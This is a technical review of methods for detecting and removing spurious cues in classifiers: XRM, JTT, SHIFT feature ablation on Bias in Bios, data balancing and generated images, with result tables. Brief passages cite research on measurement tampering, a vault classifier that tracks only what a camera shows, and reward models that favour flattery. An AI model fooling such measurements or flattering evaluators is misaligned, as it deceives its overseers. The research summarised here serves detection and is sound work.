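*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method for discovering groups defeats its own purpose if it needs group labels to choose its settings. The paper's alternative trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. Testing each network on the other half shows which examples it gets wrong when it cannot have memorised them.

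Pezeshki and colleagues deliberately make both networks more biased during training. In a two-class task, if a network predicts a label with probability p for an example it was not trained on, that label replaces the original with probability 2p − 1. Suppose one network was not trained on a particular duck in a meadow and calls it a landbird with probability 0.9. The duck's label in the other network's training data then becomes landbird with probability 0.8. As these changes accumulate, the labels come to depend more on the background than on the bird. After training, they put any example whose original label differs from either network's prediction into the minority environment. They choose the settings that change the most labels, which requires no group labels.

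The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after repair. The starting points differ because the studies trained and tuned their baseline networks differently.

| Method | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues) | None | 63.3% → 76.2% | 40.3% → 53.7% |
| Class means (Li and colleagues) | None | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% |
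| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | Validation set | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| XRM with group DRO (Pezeshki and colleagues) | None | 66.4% → 88.1% | 54.3% → 89.1% |

Pezeshki and colleagues found that group DRO did slightly better with the inferred groups than with human labels, which gave 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The inferred groups were less dependable with other training methods. When the researchers cut every group in CivilComments to the same size, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with the inferred groups and 71.1% with the human-labeled groups.

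They also applied the method to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that has no group labels. Among images the networks had not been trained on, the correctly classified planes were mostly against blue sky, and the correctly classified deer were mostly in green landscapes. The misclassified examples were less typical. A person still had to look at the pictures to identify the background as the likely cue.

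### Candidate groups from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could make this inspection easier, because each one suggests a property that the failing examples might share. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained an SAE on the activations of Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects in photographs, and looked at the examples that activated each feature most. One feature responded to hands. Its strongest examples included images in which the network reported a knife or a mobile phone that was absent or hard to make out.

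This suggests testing the network on pictures of empty hands. The examples alone do not show how often it makes the mistake or whether the hand feature causes it. To find out, one would have to count the errors on such pictures and check whether ablating the feature reduces them.

Chance findings are also likely because an SAE can have thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that many of them will appear to correlate with any chosen target. If 10,000 features had no relation to a network's errors, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would select about 100.

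Labels for the cue make the search much easier. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It compares each SAE feature's average activation on images with and without a known spurious attribute, and selects the feature if the difference exceeds a threshold. This can locate the cue inside the network, but someone must first identify the cue and label the images for it.

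### When the recovered groups are the wrong ones

Clusters can reflect differences unrelated to failure. Sohoni and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not, after removing 95% of the 8s. Their clustering method, GEORGE, produced a cluster that matched the rare 8s reasonably well in 80% of runs, but in 60% of runs the method also split the 7s by writing style. They found that using too many clusters produced spurious ones, which made worst-cluster accuracy unstable and too pessimistic.

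Clusters may also reveal a different cue from the one researchers are looking for. Delzer and Bender clustered explanations of a network's decisions on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They wanted to separate the images by a colour cast, but the clusters separated them by a black bar that covered part of a few images. The bar appeared in only one class, so it could also have served as a spurious cue. But the clusters could not be used to measure accuracy with and without the colour cast.

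Mislabelled examples are a particular problem for methods that use a network's mistakes to find counterexamples. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, including 100 counterexamples and 200 images from the majority groups with the wrong label. A network that relies wholly on the cue will get all 300 wrong. If JTT gives them more weight, two thirds of the extra weight goes to wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues note that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, treats confident mistakes on unseen examples as evidence that a label is wrong. A confident mistake may therefore mean that the example is mislabelled or that it is a counterexample that should get more weight, and the size of the mistake is not enough to distinguish the two.

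The methods can also lower accuracy when the core cue is easier to learn than the spurious one. In a version of the coloured digits where colour was the core cue, standard training reached 75% accuracy, while XRM followed by group DRO reached 40%. Pezeshki and colleagues cite a proof that no method can infer the right groups in every case without further knowledge. Their method, XRM, suits tasks in which the feature a network learns fastest is the one it should ignore.

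None of these methods can find counterexamples in ambiguous data. On such data, clustering can only divide the waterbirds by some other property, and the network's mistakes will be on images that are unusual or mislabelled for other reasons. Li and colleagues' method skips a class if none of its examples is closer to another class's mean than to its own class's mean. That can happen because the network ignores the background or because the data contains no waterbirds on land, so finding no minority group is not evidence that the classifier is safe to use.

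## Nurses and professors: removing gender features from a biography classifier

If the core and spurious cues agree in every training example, there are no counterexamples for clustering and reweighting to find. The network's activations may still show which cue it uses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this idea on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. With their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a researcher lists the internal features that most affect the classifier's decisions, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and removes those.

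### Two classifiers that give the same answers

Samuel Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, sets out the general problem behind this experiment. Let D be the full range of inputs for a task and Dₐ the ambiguous part of it, on which the cues always agree. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on Dₐ if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ.

One of the two classifiers uses the intended cue and is more accurate on D as a whole. The task is to identify it from inputs in Dₐ and the activations of both classifiers. Labelled examples on which the two disagree are not allowed, because they would reveal the answer.

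Dₐ contains biographies of male professors and female nurses, while D also contains biographies of female professors and male nurses. A classifier that recognises profession and one that recognises gender therefore give the same answer on every biography in Dₐ.

Marks distinguishes a hard and a relaxed version of the problem. In the hard version, the researcher has no inputs from the task outside Dₐ. The relaxed version adds such inputs without labels, for example biographies that include some male nurses but aren't labelled by profession. Lee and colleagues' method of training output layers to disagree needs these unlabelled inputs and then a few labels, which even the relaxed version doesn't allow. Both versions allow other unlabelled text, such as the text on which a language model was originally trained. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version, because he is unsure whether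 developers will have many inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

Fully ambiguous data can arise in ordinary ways. Marks and colleagues mention tasks in which the inputs for different classes come from different sources. For example, one hospital might supply all the X-rays of sick patients and another all the X-rays of healthy ones. They also object in principle to relying on counterexamples. A cue is spurious because nobody intended the classifier to use it, no matter how well it predicts the label.

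Marks is mainly interested in AI systems whose mistakes people cannot easily see. In one of his examples, the desired classifier reports whether a diamond is in a vault, while a second classifier reports only whether the diamond appears on the vault's camera. The two agree as long as nobody tampers with the camera. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark for this kind of tampering. The benchmark belongs to the relaxed version because it includes unlabelled cases in which the measurements may be wrong.

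### The biased classifier

Marks and colleagues took their data from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained the classifier on an ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier is built on Pythia-70M, a small language model with about 70 million parameters. The model splits a biography into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its six layers computes an activation vector for every token. The researchers averaged the second-to-last layer's vectors over all the tokens and used logistic regression to fit a linear classifier to these averages, leaving the language model unchanged.

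They then measured two accuracies on the balanced set. Profession accuracy is the share of biographies whose profession the classifier gets right. Gender accuracy is the share whose gender it gets right, if "nurse" is treated as a guess that the person is a woman and "professor" as a guess that the person is a man. A perfect profession classifier would have a gender accuracy of 50%, because half of the nurses are men and half of the professors are women.

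The classifier scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender. Let s be its accuracy on the two groups it saw in training and u its accuracy on the two unseen groups. Then

profession accuracy = (s + u)/2 and gender accuracy = (s + 1 − u)/2,

which gives s = 99.3% and u = 24.5%. Accuracy in the worst group was 24.4%, so the classifier did about equally badly on female professors and male nurses. A classifier that used only gender would have got nearly all of these people wrong. This one must have used some information about professions, but gender usually outweighed it.

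### Finding the features that matter

For SHIFT, Marks and colleagues first trained 19 sparse autoencoders on Pythia's activations, one for the input embeddings and three for each layer, using general text from The Pile corpus. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its activation vector has entries. The part of an activation vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is the error term. The researchers keep the error terms in the calculation, so the language model behaves exactly as before until they change a feature.

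The next step is to find out which features the classifier uses. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in some output m when the feature's activation a takes a different value:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean).

The term do(a = a_patch) means running the network on x_clean but overwriting a with the value it has on another input, x_patch. Suppose x_clean is "The teacher", x_patch is "The teachers", and m is log P("are") − log P("is"), the model's preference for the plural verb. A feature with a large indirect effect then strongly influences which verb the model predicts.

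A biography has no natural counterpart of this kind, so for the classifier they set a_patch to zero. Here m is the loss, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A positive indirect effect means removing the feature makes the correct label less probable.

An exact calculation would need a separate run of the network for every feature. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming that m changes in a straight line as a changes:

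IE ≈ ∇ₐm × (a_patch − a_clean),

where the gradient ∇ₐm is the slope of m at a_clean. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for all the features at once.

The estimate can be far too low if the classifier is already confident. For example, a classifier might have a single feature a, a score of 4a for the correct label and a loss of log(1 + e^(−4a)). If a is 1, setting it to zero raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.69, so the true indirect effect is about 0.67. But attribution patching uses the slope at a = 1, which is only −0.07, so it estimates an effect of 0.07.

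A method based on integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope over N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ₐm(αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean),

where the sum covers α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N and ∇ₐm(·) is the slope at the point in brackets. With N = 10, the value that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in the example is 0.77, which is much closer. The calculation takes longer, and the extra cost grows with N and with the depth of the network. When they compared both estimates with exact values on a grammar task, attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated some effects in the earliest layers. They therefore used integrated gradients.

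For each feature, they added up the effects over all the tokens in a biography and averaged the totals over the biographies. They kept the 67 features whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold. They also estimated how these features affect one another and call the resulting network a sparse feature circuit. The repair uses only the list of features.

Such a short list could miss much of what a model does. Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, where about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons (single entries of the activation vectors) accounted for only half. These tests support the list of 67 only indirectly, since they concern grammar rather than biographies.

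### What the inspection forecast

The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the passages in The Pile that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities it affected most. One feature responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more probable, so they marked it as irrelevant. A third had no clear pattern in the text that activated it, but it made words such as "himself", "beard" and "bald" more probable. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task, and many of these detected gendered pronouns or names.

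A profession classifier that depends heavily on pronouns and names will probably do badly on female professors and male nurses. The researchers could have predicted this from the features alone, without seeing a single biography from either group. But they already knew what to expect, because they had built the bias into the data. A harder test would be to give the same 67 features to someone who did not know how the classifier had been trained.

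The forecast also did not include a figure for the classifier's accuracy on the unseen groups, because counting irrelevant features does not measure the size of their effects.

The experiment also doesn't show how often such a forecast would be a false alarm. Marks suggests that if two classifiers behave identically, one should prefer the classifier with fewer suspicious features. But he and his colleagues inspected only the biased classifier. If a classifier with good accuracy on all four groups also had many gender features among its most influential ones, the number of such features would be less informative. Marks thinks the lack of a good classifier for comparison probably made their task harder.

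The passages from The Pile may include female professors and male nurses, and a commenter on Marks's post suggested that this brings the experiment closer to the relaxed version of the problem. Marks replied that he expected he could interpret the features about as well using only the ambiguous biographies.

### What the ablation repaired

To repair the classifier, Marks and colleagues set the 55 irrelevant features to zero in the language model. In an optional last step, they fitted a new linear classifier to the same ambiguous biographies, using activations from the ablated model. The labels still fit gender and profession equally well, but the activations now contain much less information about gender, so the new classifier has to rely mainly on profession.

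The conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added a control with random features. The table gives all the results for Pythia-70M on the balanced set.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Ablation of random features | 24.4% | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 83.3% | 60.1% |
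| SHIFT | 76.0% | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Feature skyline | 62.9% | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the ablation, which raised worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points. Retraining added another 13. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct professions, so it shows what accuracy is possible with counterexamples. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's profession accuracy and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy, without using any labelled counterexamples.

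The random ablation tests whether removing any 55 features would have helped. It changed almost nothing, but it is a fairly weak control. On a sample of 512 tokens, no more than 45% of the features in any autoencoder were active, so many of the random features were probably already at zero. A stricter control would choose features at random from the 67 that affect the classifier.

Concept bottleneck probing tests whether describing the core cue can replace finding the spurious one. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "professor" and "tenure". They measured how similar each biography's activations were to those of each keyword, then trained a linear classifier on the 20 similarities, still using only the ambiguous biographies. This simple method removed much of the bias, but a gender accuracy of 60.1% means that the similarities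 still contained some information about gender.

The two skylines use information that SHIFT does not have. For the feature skyline, the researchers used the labelled balanced set to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy, and ablated them. This tests how well they had chosen the features by hand. Profession accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, and they conclude that their choice was optimal or nearly so. But any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely.

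SHIFT's apparent advantage over this skyline on the worst group is also doubtful. If the four groups are the same size, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average accuracy of 84.2% on the two unseen groups. Neither group's accuracy could then be below 68.4%, yet the reported worst-group accuracy is 62.9%. The figures may come from different samples of the data.

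The neuron skyline tests whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons but could interpret hardly any of them. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential units from 0 to 100, giving neurons an average of 36.0 and autoencoder features 81.5. Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced set to choose 55 neurons and replaced each with its average value. This raised worst-group accuracy to only 41.5%, because the neurons that contributed most to recognising gender also helped to recognise the profession. Some units in the skin-lesion classifier similarly responded to both lesions and coloured patches.

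### The same experiment with a larger model

The conference version repeats the experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. This time the researchers could use Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders. They found 46 influential features and judged 43 of them irrelevant.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
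| Original classifier | 18.2% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Ablation of random features | 18.0% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 86.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| SHIFT | 50.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.9% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Feature skyline | 56.7% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| Neuron skyline | 5.6% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Oracle | 93.1% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Marks and colleagues deliberately started with a bad classifier. Many of Gemma's layers worked equally well on the ambiguous data, so the researchers used the balanced set to pick the layer from which the classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how much SHIFT would help a typical classifier built on Gemma. They did not use the balanced set to tune SHIFT itself.

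The share of irrelevant features was also a poor predictor of accuracy across the two models. It was higher for Gemma (43 of 46) than for Pythia (55 of 67). Gemma's classifier did worse in the worst group, as one might expect, but it predicted profession more accurately overall.

Retraining mattered much more for Gemma. The ablation alone almost eliminated the dependence on gender, but worst-group accuracy reached only 50.0%. The other figures imply that the worst group was one of the two unseen groups and that accuracy on the other was about 99%. Since gender no longer had much influence, the classifier was probably getting one profession almost entirely right and the other wrong about half the time. This would happen if the ablation had shifted all the scores towards one label. Fitting a new linear classifier can correct such a shift, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%.

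The ablation left only three of the 46 features, so the retrained classifier probably also used information about professions from outside the original list. That list contains the features the biased classifier relied on, and a language model may represent a good deal of information about the core cue that such a classifier hardly uses. Similarly, on Waterbirds, a network that relied on the background had also learned to recognise birds.

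Concept bottleneck probing did much better on Gemma than on Pythia. In the worst group, it came within about six points of SHIFT with retraining, and it doesn't need autoencoders or anyone to inspect features. But developers have to describe the core cue in a list of words, which is easy when the task is telling nurses from professors but would be harder for many other tasks.

### Limits of the method

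A researcher can inspect only what the autoencoders reconstruct. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues report a remaining error of 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Nobody can interpret this error, so a spurious cue encoded there would remain after the repair. The error can matter a great deal, because in the grammar tests the model performed much worse when they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the biography experiment, however, gender accuracy fell almost to 50% even after retraining, so the error terms probably gave the linear classifier little usable information about gender.

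In Gemma, the researchers also could not interpret some features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text, so they left them out of the inspection and did not ablate them. These features can have large effects on the output.

Training the autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once per model. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on about two billion tokens, for a language model that is tiny by current standards. They describe the compute required as the main obstacle to using their methods on larger models that don't already have published autoencoders.

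They also acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative. Different people may describe the same feature differently, and their descriptions may depend on the task they have in mind. The accuracy figures are the main quantitative evidence that the features are useful, and all come from one pair of professions. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later re-examination of the Pythia experiment, reports that sparse autoencoders are not needed for this dataset.

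Gender is also an unusually easy cue to recognise. Marks doubts that the method would work for a classifier that should judge whether statements are true but has learned to judge whether smart people would believe them. He expects researchers could find the influential features but could not tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans". Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, and these could look the same for both features on statements that people can check. Interpreting features this way has the same weakness as judging a classifier by its behaviour, which the method was supposed to avoid. Marks hopes researchers will instead learn to interpret a feature by how it interacts with other features.

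He is more optimistic about the diamond in the vault. A classifier that reports only what the camera shows must always depend on features related to cameras, while a classifier that tracks the diamond itself may not need them. He argues that even with current tools, researchers should be able to tell whether a classifier's answer depends on the camera.

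## Feature ablation compared with group labels, data balancing and word deletion

SHIFT removed most of the gender bias from the biography classifier by ablating features that a researcher had judged irrelevant. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, Tim Hua and colleagues re-examined the Pythia-70M experiment and found that deleting a few kinds of words can work about as well.

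They first split the 55 ablated features by their position in the network. Ten belong to the autoencoder just after the embedding, the step that replaces each token with a fixed vector. The model has not yet combined information from different tokens there, so each feature can respond only to an individual token, such as "she". Ablating these ten features alone gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The two sets remove much of the same information, presumably because later layers compute much of their information about gender from the same words.

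They then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new linear classifier on the same ambiguous set. Using layer 1 activations, it reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

SHIFT and word deletion differ more in accuracy when both use the same layer. SHIFT's results come from layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5% accuracy. A developer with only ambiguous biographies would have had little reason to prefer layer 1, because classifiers on either layer can do well on such data.

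Hua and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the embeddings of a different language model. After word deletion, accuracy was 92.7%, slightly higher than the 89% of a classifier trained on balanced biographies with all their words. Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so this classifier had little information beyond how often each word occurred, which seems to be enough to tell nurses from professors.

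### Replies to the re-test

Hua and colleagues think the Bias in Bios dataset is too simple to test SHIFT, though they don't fault the method itself. They would prefer tasks that depend on concepts a model has to compute from context. They suggest, for example, looking for features that make a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, give higher scores to flattery than to correctness.

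One commenter on the post agreed that SHIFT had not beaten the simpler method, but pointed out that the original experiment had still shown that ablation left too little information about gender for a retrained classifier to learn the same rule again. The commenter's main worry was that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would probably fail wherever word deletion fails. The results with the 45 later features and with Gemma count against this, but the commenter called them very weak evidence. The worry seems reasonable, since later features can also depend mostly on pronouns.

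The same commenter noted that SHIFT has an advantage because inspecting features can expose a cue that nobody had noticed. Word deletion requires someone to know beforehand which words to remove.

A second commenter objected to the term "de-biasing", arguing that data that reflect reality are not biased and that removing true information from a model makes its behaviour less predictable. The objection is weaker for this experiment, because the experimenters deliberately made gender a perfect predictor. It is more relevant to a real classifier, where gender may carry some information about profession.

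### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SHIFT also became the basis of a test for autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, train a classifier on ambiguous data, ablate features related to the unwanted cue, and measure accuracy on balanced data. Their Spurious Correlation Removal score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

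where A_base is the classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means that the ablation closed the whole gap. For the Pythia classifier of Marks and colleagues, the score is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

To choose features quickly, Karvonen and colleagues estimate each one's effect on a linear classifier as

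I = (d·P)(ā₁ − ā₀).

Here d is the direction that the feature adds to the activations, P is the classifier's weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the concept. If a feature adds 0.5 to the score per unit of activation, and its average activation is 2.0 in women's biographies and 0.2 in men's, then I = 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. A feature that is equally active in both groups has I = 0, however much it affects the score.

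In one version, a language model replaces the researcher in judging which features are irrelevant. For each feature, the model is given five passages that activate it and the words it promotes. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (Cohen's κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A faster version selects the features that most affect a second classifier, trained to predict the spurious cue. This version needs labels for the cue, so it cannot show whether inspecting the features would have revealed that cue.

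The test uses two pairs of professions from Bias in Bios and several pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. In the reviews, the two concepts are product category and sentiment. With the best autoencoder for each pair, ablation in Pythia raised profession accuracy from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. Gender accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, respectively.

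The classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve gender classification. Accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for the first pair and from 69% to 94% for the second. The score therefore measures how well an autoencoder separates two concepts, regardless of which one a developer would want to keep.

They also found that training the Gemma classifier in large batches left its gender accuracy below 55%, so it had little bias to remove. They used smaller batches to make it rely on both concepts. An ordinary training setting can evidently matter as much as a repair, but a developer with only ambiguous data could not tell which setting to choose.

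Newer autoencoder designs did better than the standard one. TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, reached 90% accuracy on profession in Pythia with a single autoencoder at layer 4, compared with 88% for standard autoencoders throughout the network. The best scores came from autoencoders with about 20 to 100 active features per input.

A related score, for data without a second label, measures whether ablating one class's features harms that class's classifier more than it harms the other classifiers. Without the language-model filter, an untrained autoencoder scored relatively well. About 9,000 of its features were active at once, several times as many as the 2,304 numbers in Gemma's activation vector.

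Karvonen and colleagues wanted to rank autoencoders rather than find the best way to erase a concept, so their results do not include word deletion as a baseline. The commenter who questioned SHIFT's generality suggested using the Amazon reviews for a comparison with word deletion. In such reviews, deleting words like "terrible" would not remove the negative sentiment from a sentence like "it broke after a week". Hua and colleagues say that later studies, including the SAEBench collection of tests, have found promising results on more complex datasets, but they consider these datasets fairly artificial and know of no attempt to separate concepts such as flattery and correctness.

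### Rare features and single features

An autoencoder can help only if it has a feature for the cue. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) try to improve coverage of rare concepts by training autoencoders further on text from the relevant subject. For the biography task, they used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of similar text from The Pile. Using the specialised autoencoders in SHIFT instead of the general ones raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%, according to their summary.

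However, nobody inspected the features in this experiment. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled counterexamples to rank the features by their contribution to gender accuracy, and used profession accuracy on a development set to choose how many to ablate. The gain suggests that specialised autoencoders separate gender from profession more cleanly, but it does not show whether they also make an unfamiliar cue easier for a person to recognise.

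Ablating a single feature may have little effect, as a study of aircraft photographs shows. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the final activations of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He selected eight features that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he compared two interventions using the 50 image patches that activated it most.

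Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image never changed the predicted aircraft. It lowered the network's margin, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival, by 0.11 on average. Blurring the patch and its neighbours lowered the margin by 4.9 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random region of the same kind changed 4.5%. Blurring a region affects every feature that depends on it, so the network may represent the same part of the aircraft in many features. Blurring also makes the image look unusual, which could explain some of the effect.

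These were parts of the aircraft itself, so the study did not test a spurious cue. Sharma also chose the features because they were easy to interpret, whereas Marks and colleagues chose theirs for their effect on the classifier and removed 55 together. The result still matters for detection. If a network encodes a background in 30 features, ablating them one at a time could leave every prediction unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the background.

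### Using group labels during training

If group labels are available, developers can change the training objective without inspecting the network's features. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, which prepares the network for the least favourable mixture of the labelled groups.

In the Waterbirds dataset, 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. Reducing this group's loss from 2 to 1 lowers the average loss by 0.012. If every other group's loss is below 1, waterbirds on land are the worst group, and the same reduction lowers the group DRO objective by 1.

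Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO. Creager and colleagues obtained 84.6% on Waterbirds with the same method and the true groups, so the details of training can change the result by several points. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that its version lost about 4.8% without two initial passes of ordinary training. It attributes this loss to the network overfitting to noisy minority examples before learning the basic features.

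Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a similar objective that needs no group labels for training. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. These examples change as the network learns, which seems to be CVaR's weakness. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples varied between 1% and 10%. The share was 19% in the fixed error set of Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to a first network's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every ten passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes.

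### Balancing the data

Subsampling is simpler. It discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 (about 3%) on CelebA.

Weighting each example by one over the size of its group balances the data without discarding any of it. However, Liu and colleagues note that reweighting methods need early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. Without either, a large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, reweighting the groups has little effect.

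The random choice of examples can matter too. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on balanced data. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) ran it without averaging over several random subsets and without the penalty that removes unhelpful features. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 62.8%, compared with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for the full procedure.

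Balancing the labels is sometimes enough, and it doesn't require knowing the spurious cue. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, Liu and colleagues found that weighting the two labels equally gave about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, which reached 69.9%.

Another change that takes little compute is to whiten the features before fitting a linear classifier. Whitening rescales and rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without whitening, a background feature with a large variance can have an advantage, because even a small weight on it can change the score considerably. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a gain of 13.5 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds over untreated features. The gain was 23.6 points over features scaled to equal variance but still correlated,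 so scaling alone lowered worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, whitening made no significant difference.

### Generating the missing images

With an image generator, developers can add examples to small groups without discarding any from the large ones. Luo and colleagues designed SAGE to do this without knowing the groups. It describes each training image with features from CLIP and clusters the images within each class. It then assigns each cluster a new token and trains the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures from a prompt that combines the class with this token. The token comes to represent whatever the cluster's images share, which may be a background.

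SAGE then generates more images for small clusters than for large ones. If cluster k has N(k) images, its basic sampling probability is

P(k) = (1/N(k)) / Σ (1/N(j)).

Two clusters of 900 and 100 images would therefore get 10% and 90% of the new images. A group split into many small clusters would get too many new images, so SAGE first merges clusters whose tokens are nearly the same. It then adds as many generated images as there are real ones, trains an ordinary classifier on both, and retrains the last layer on another generated set with equal numbers from each merged cluster.

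The extra training images contributed only a small part of the improvement. On Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while the same number of images from the unmodified generator lowered it to 70.5%. Retraining the last layer on the balanced generated set raised accuracy to as much as 88.6% even with the original training data unchanged, and the full method reached 89.5%. SAGE gets most of its gain as DFR does, by retraining the last layer on balanced data, but it uses generated images instead of labelled counterexamples.

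Other generators rely on more information. DDB, which uses an additional model to locate parts of an image, reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA in a comparison by Luo and colleagues, who group it with methods that use group labels for generation or a balanced validation set to choose between models. The method in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* depends on someone having already decided that the background should not matter. It creates versions of each image with different backgrounds and first trains the network to represent them alike. Combined with group DRO, it reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, or 89.6% without the first stage.

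### The effect of validation labels

The table compares the methods' worst-group accuracies, arranged by the group labels each method receives. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network. MaskTune trains a network, masks the part of each image that most influenced it, then continues training it on the masked images.

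| Method | Group labels used in training | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
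| Learning from Failure | None | Validation set | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Learning from Failure | None | None | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| CVaR | None | Validation set | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| CVaR | None | None | 62.0% | 36.1% |
| MaskTune | None | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
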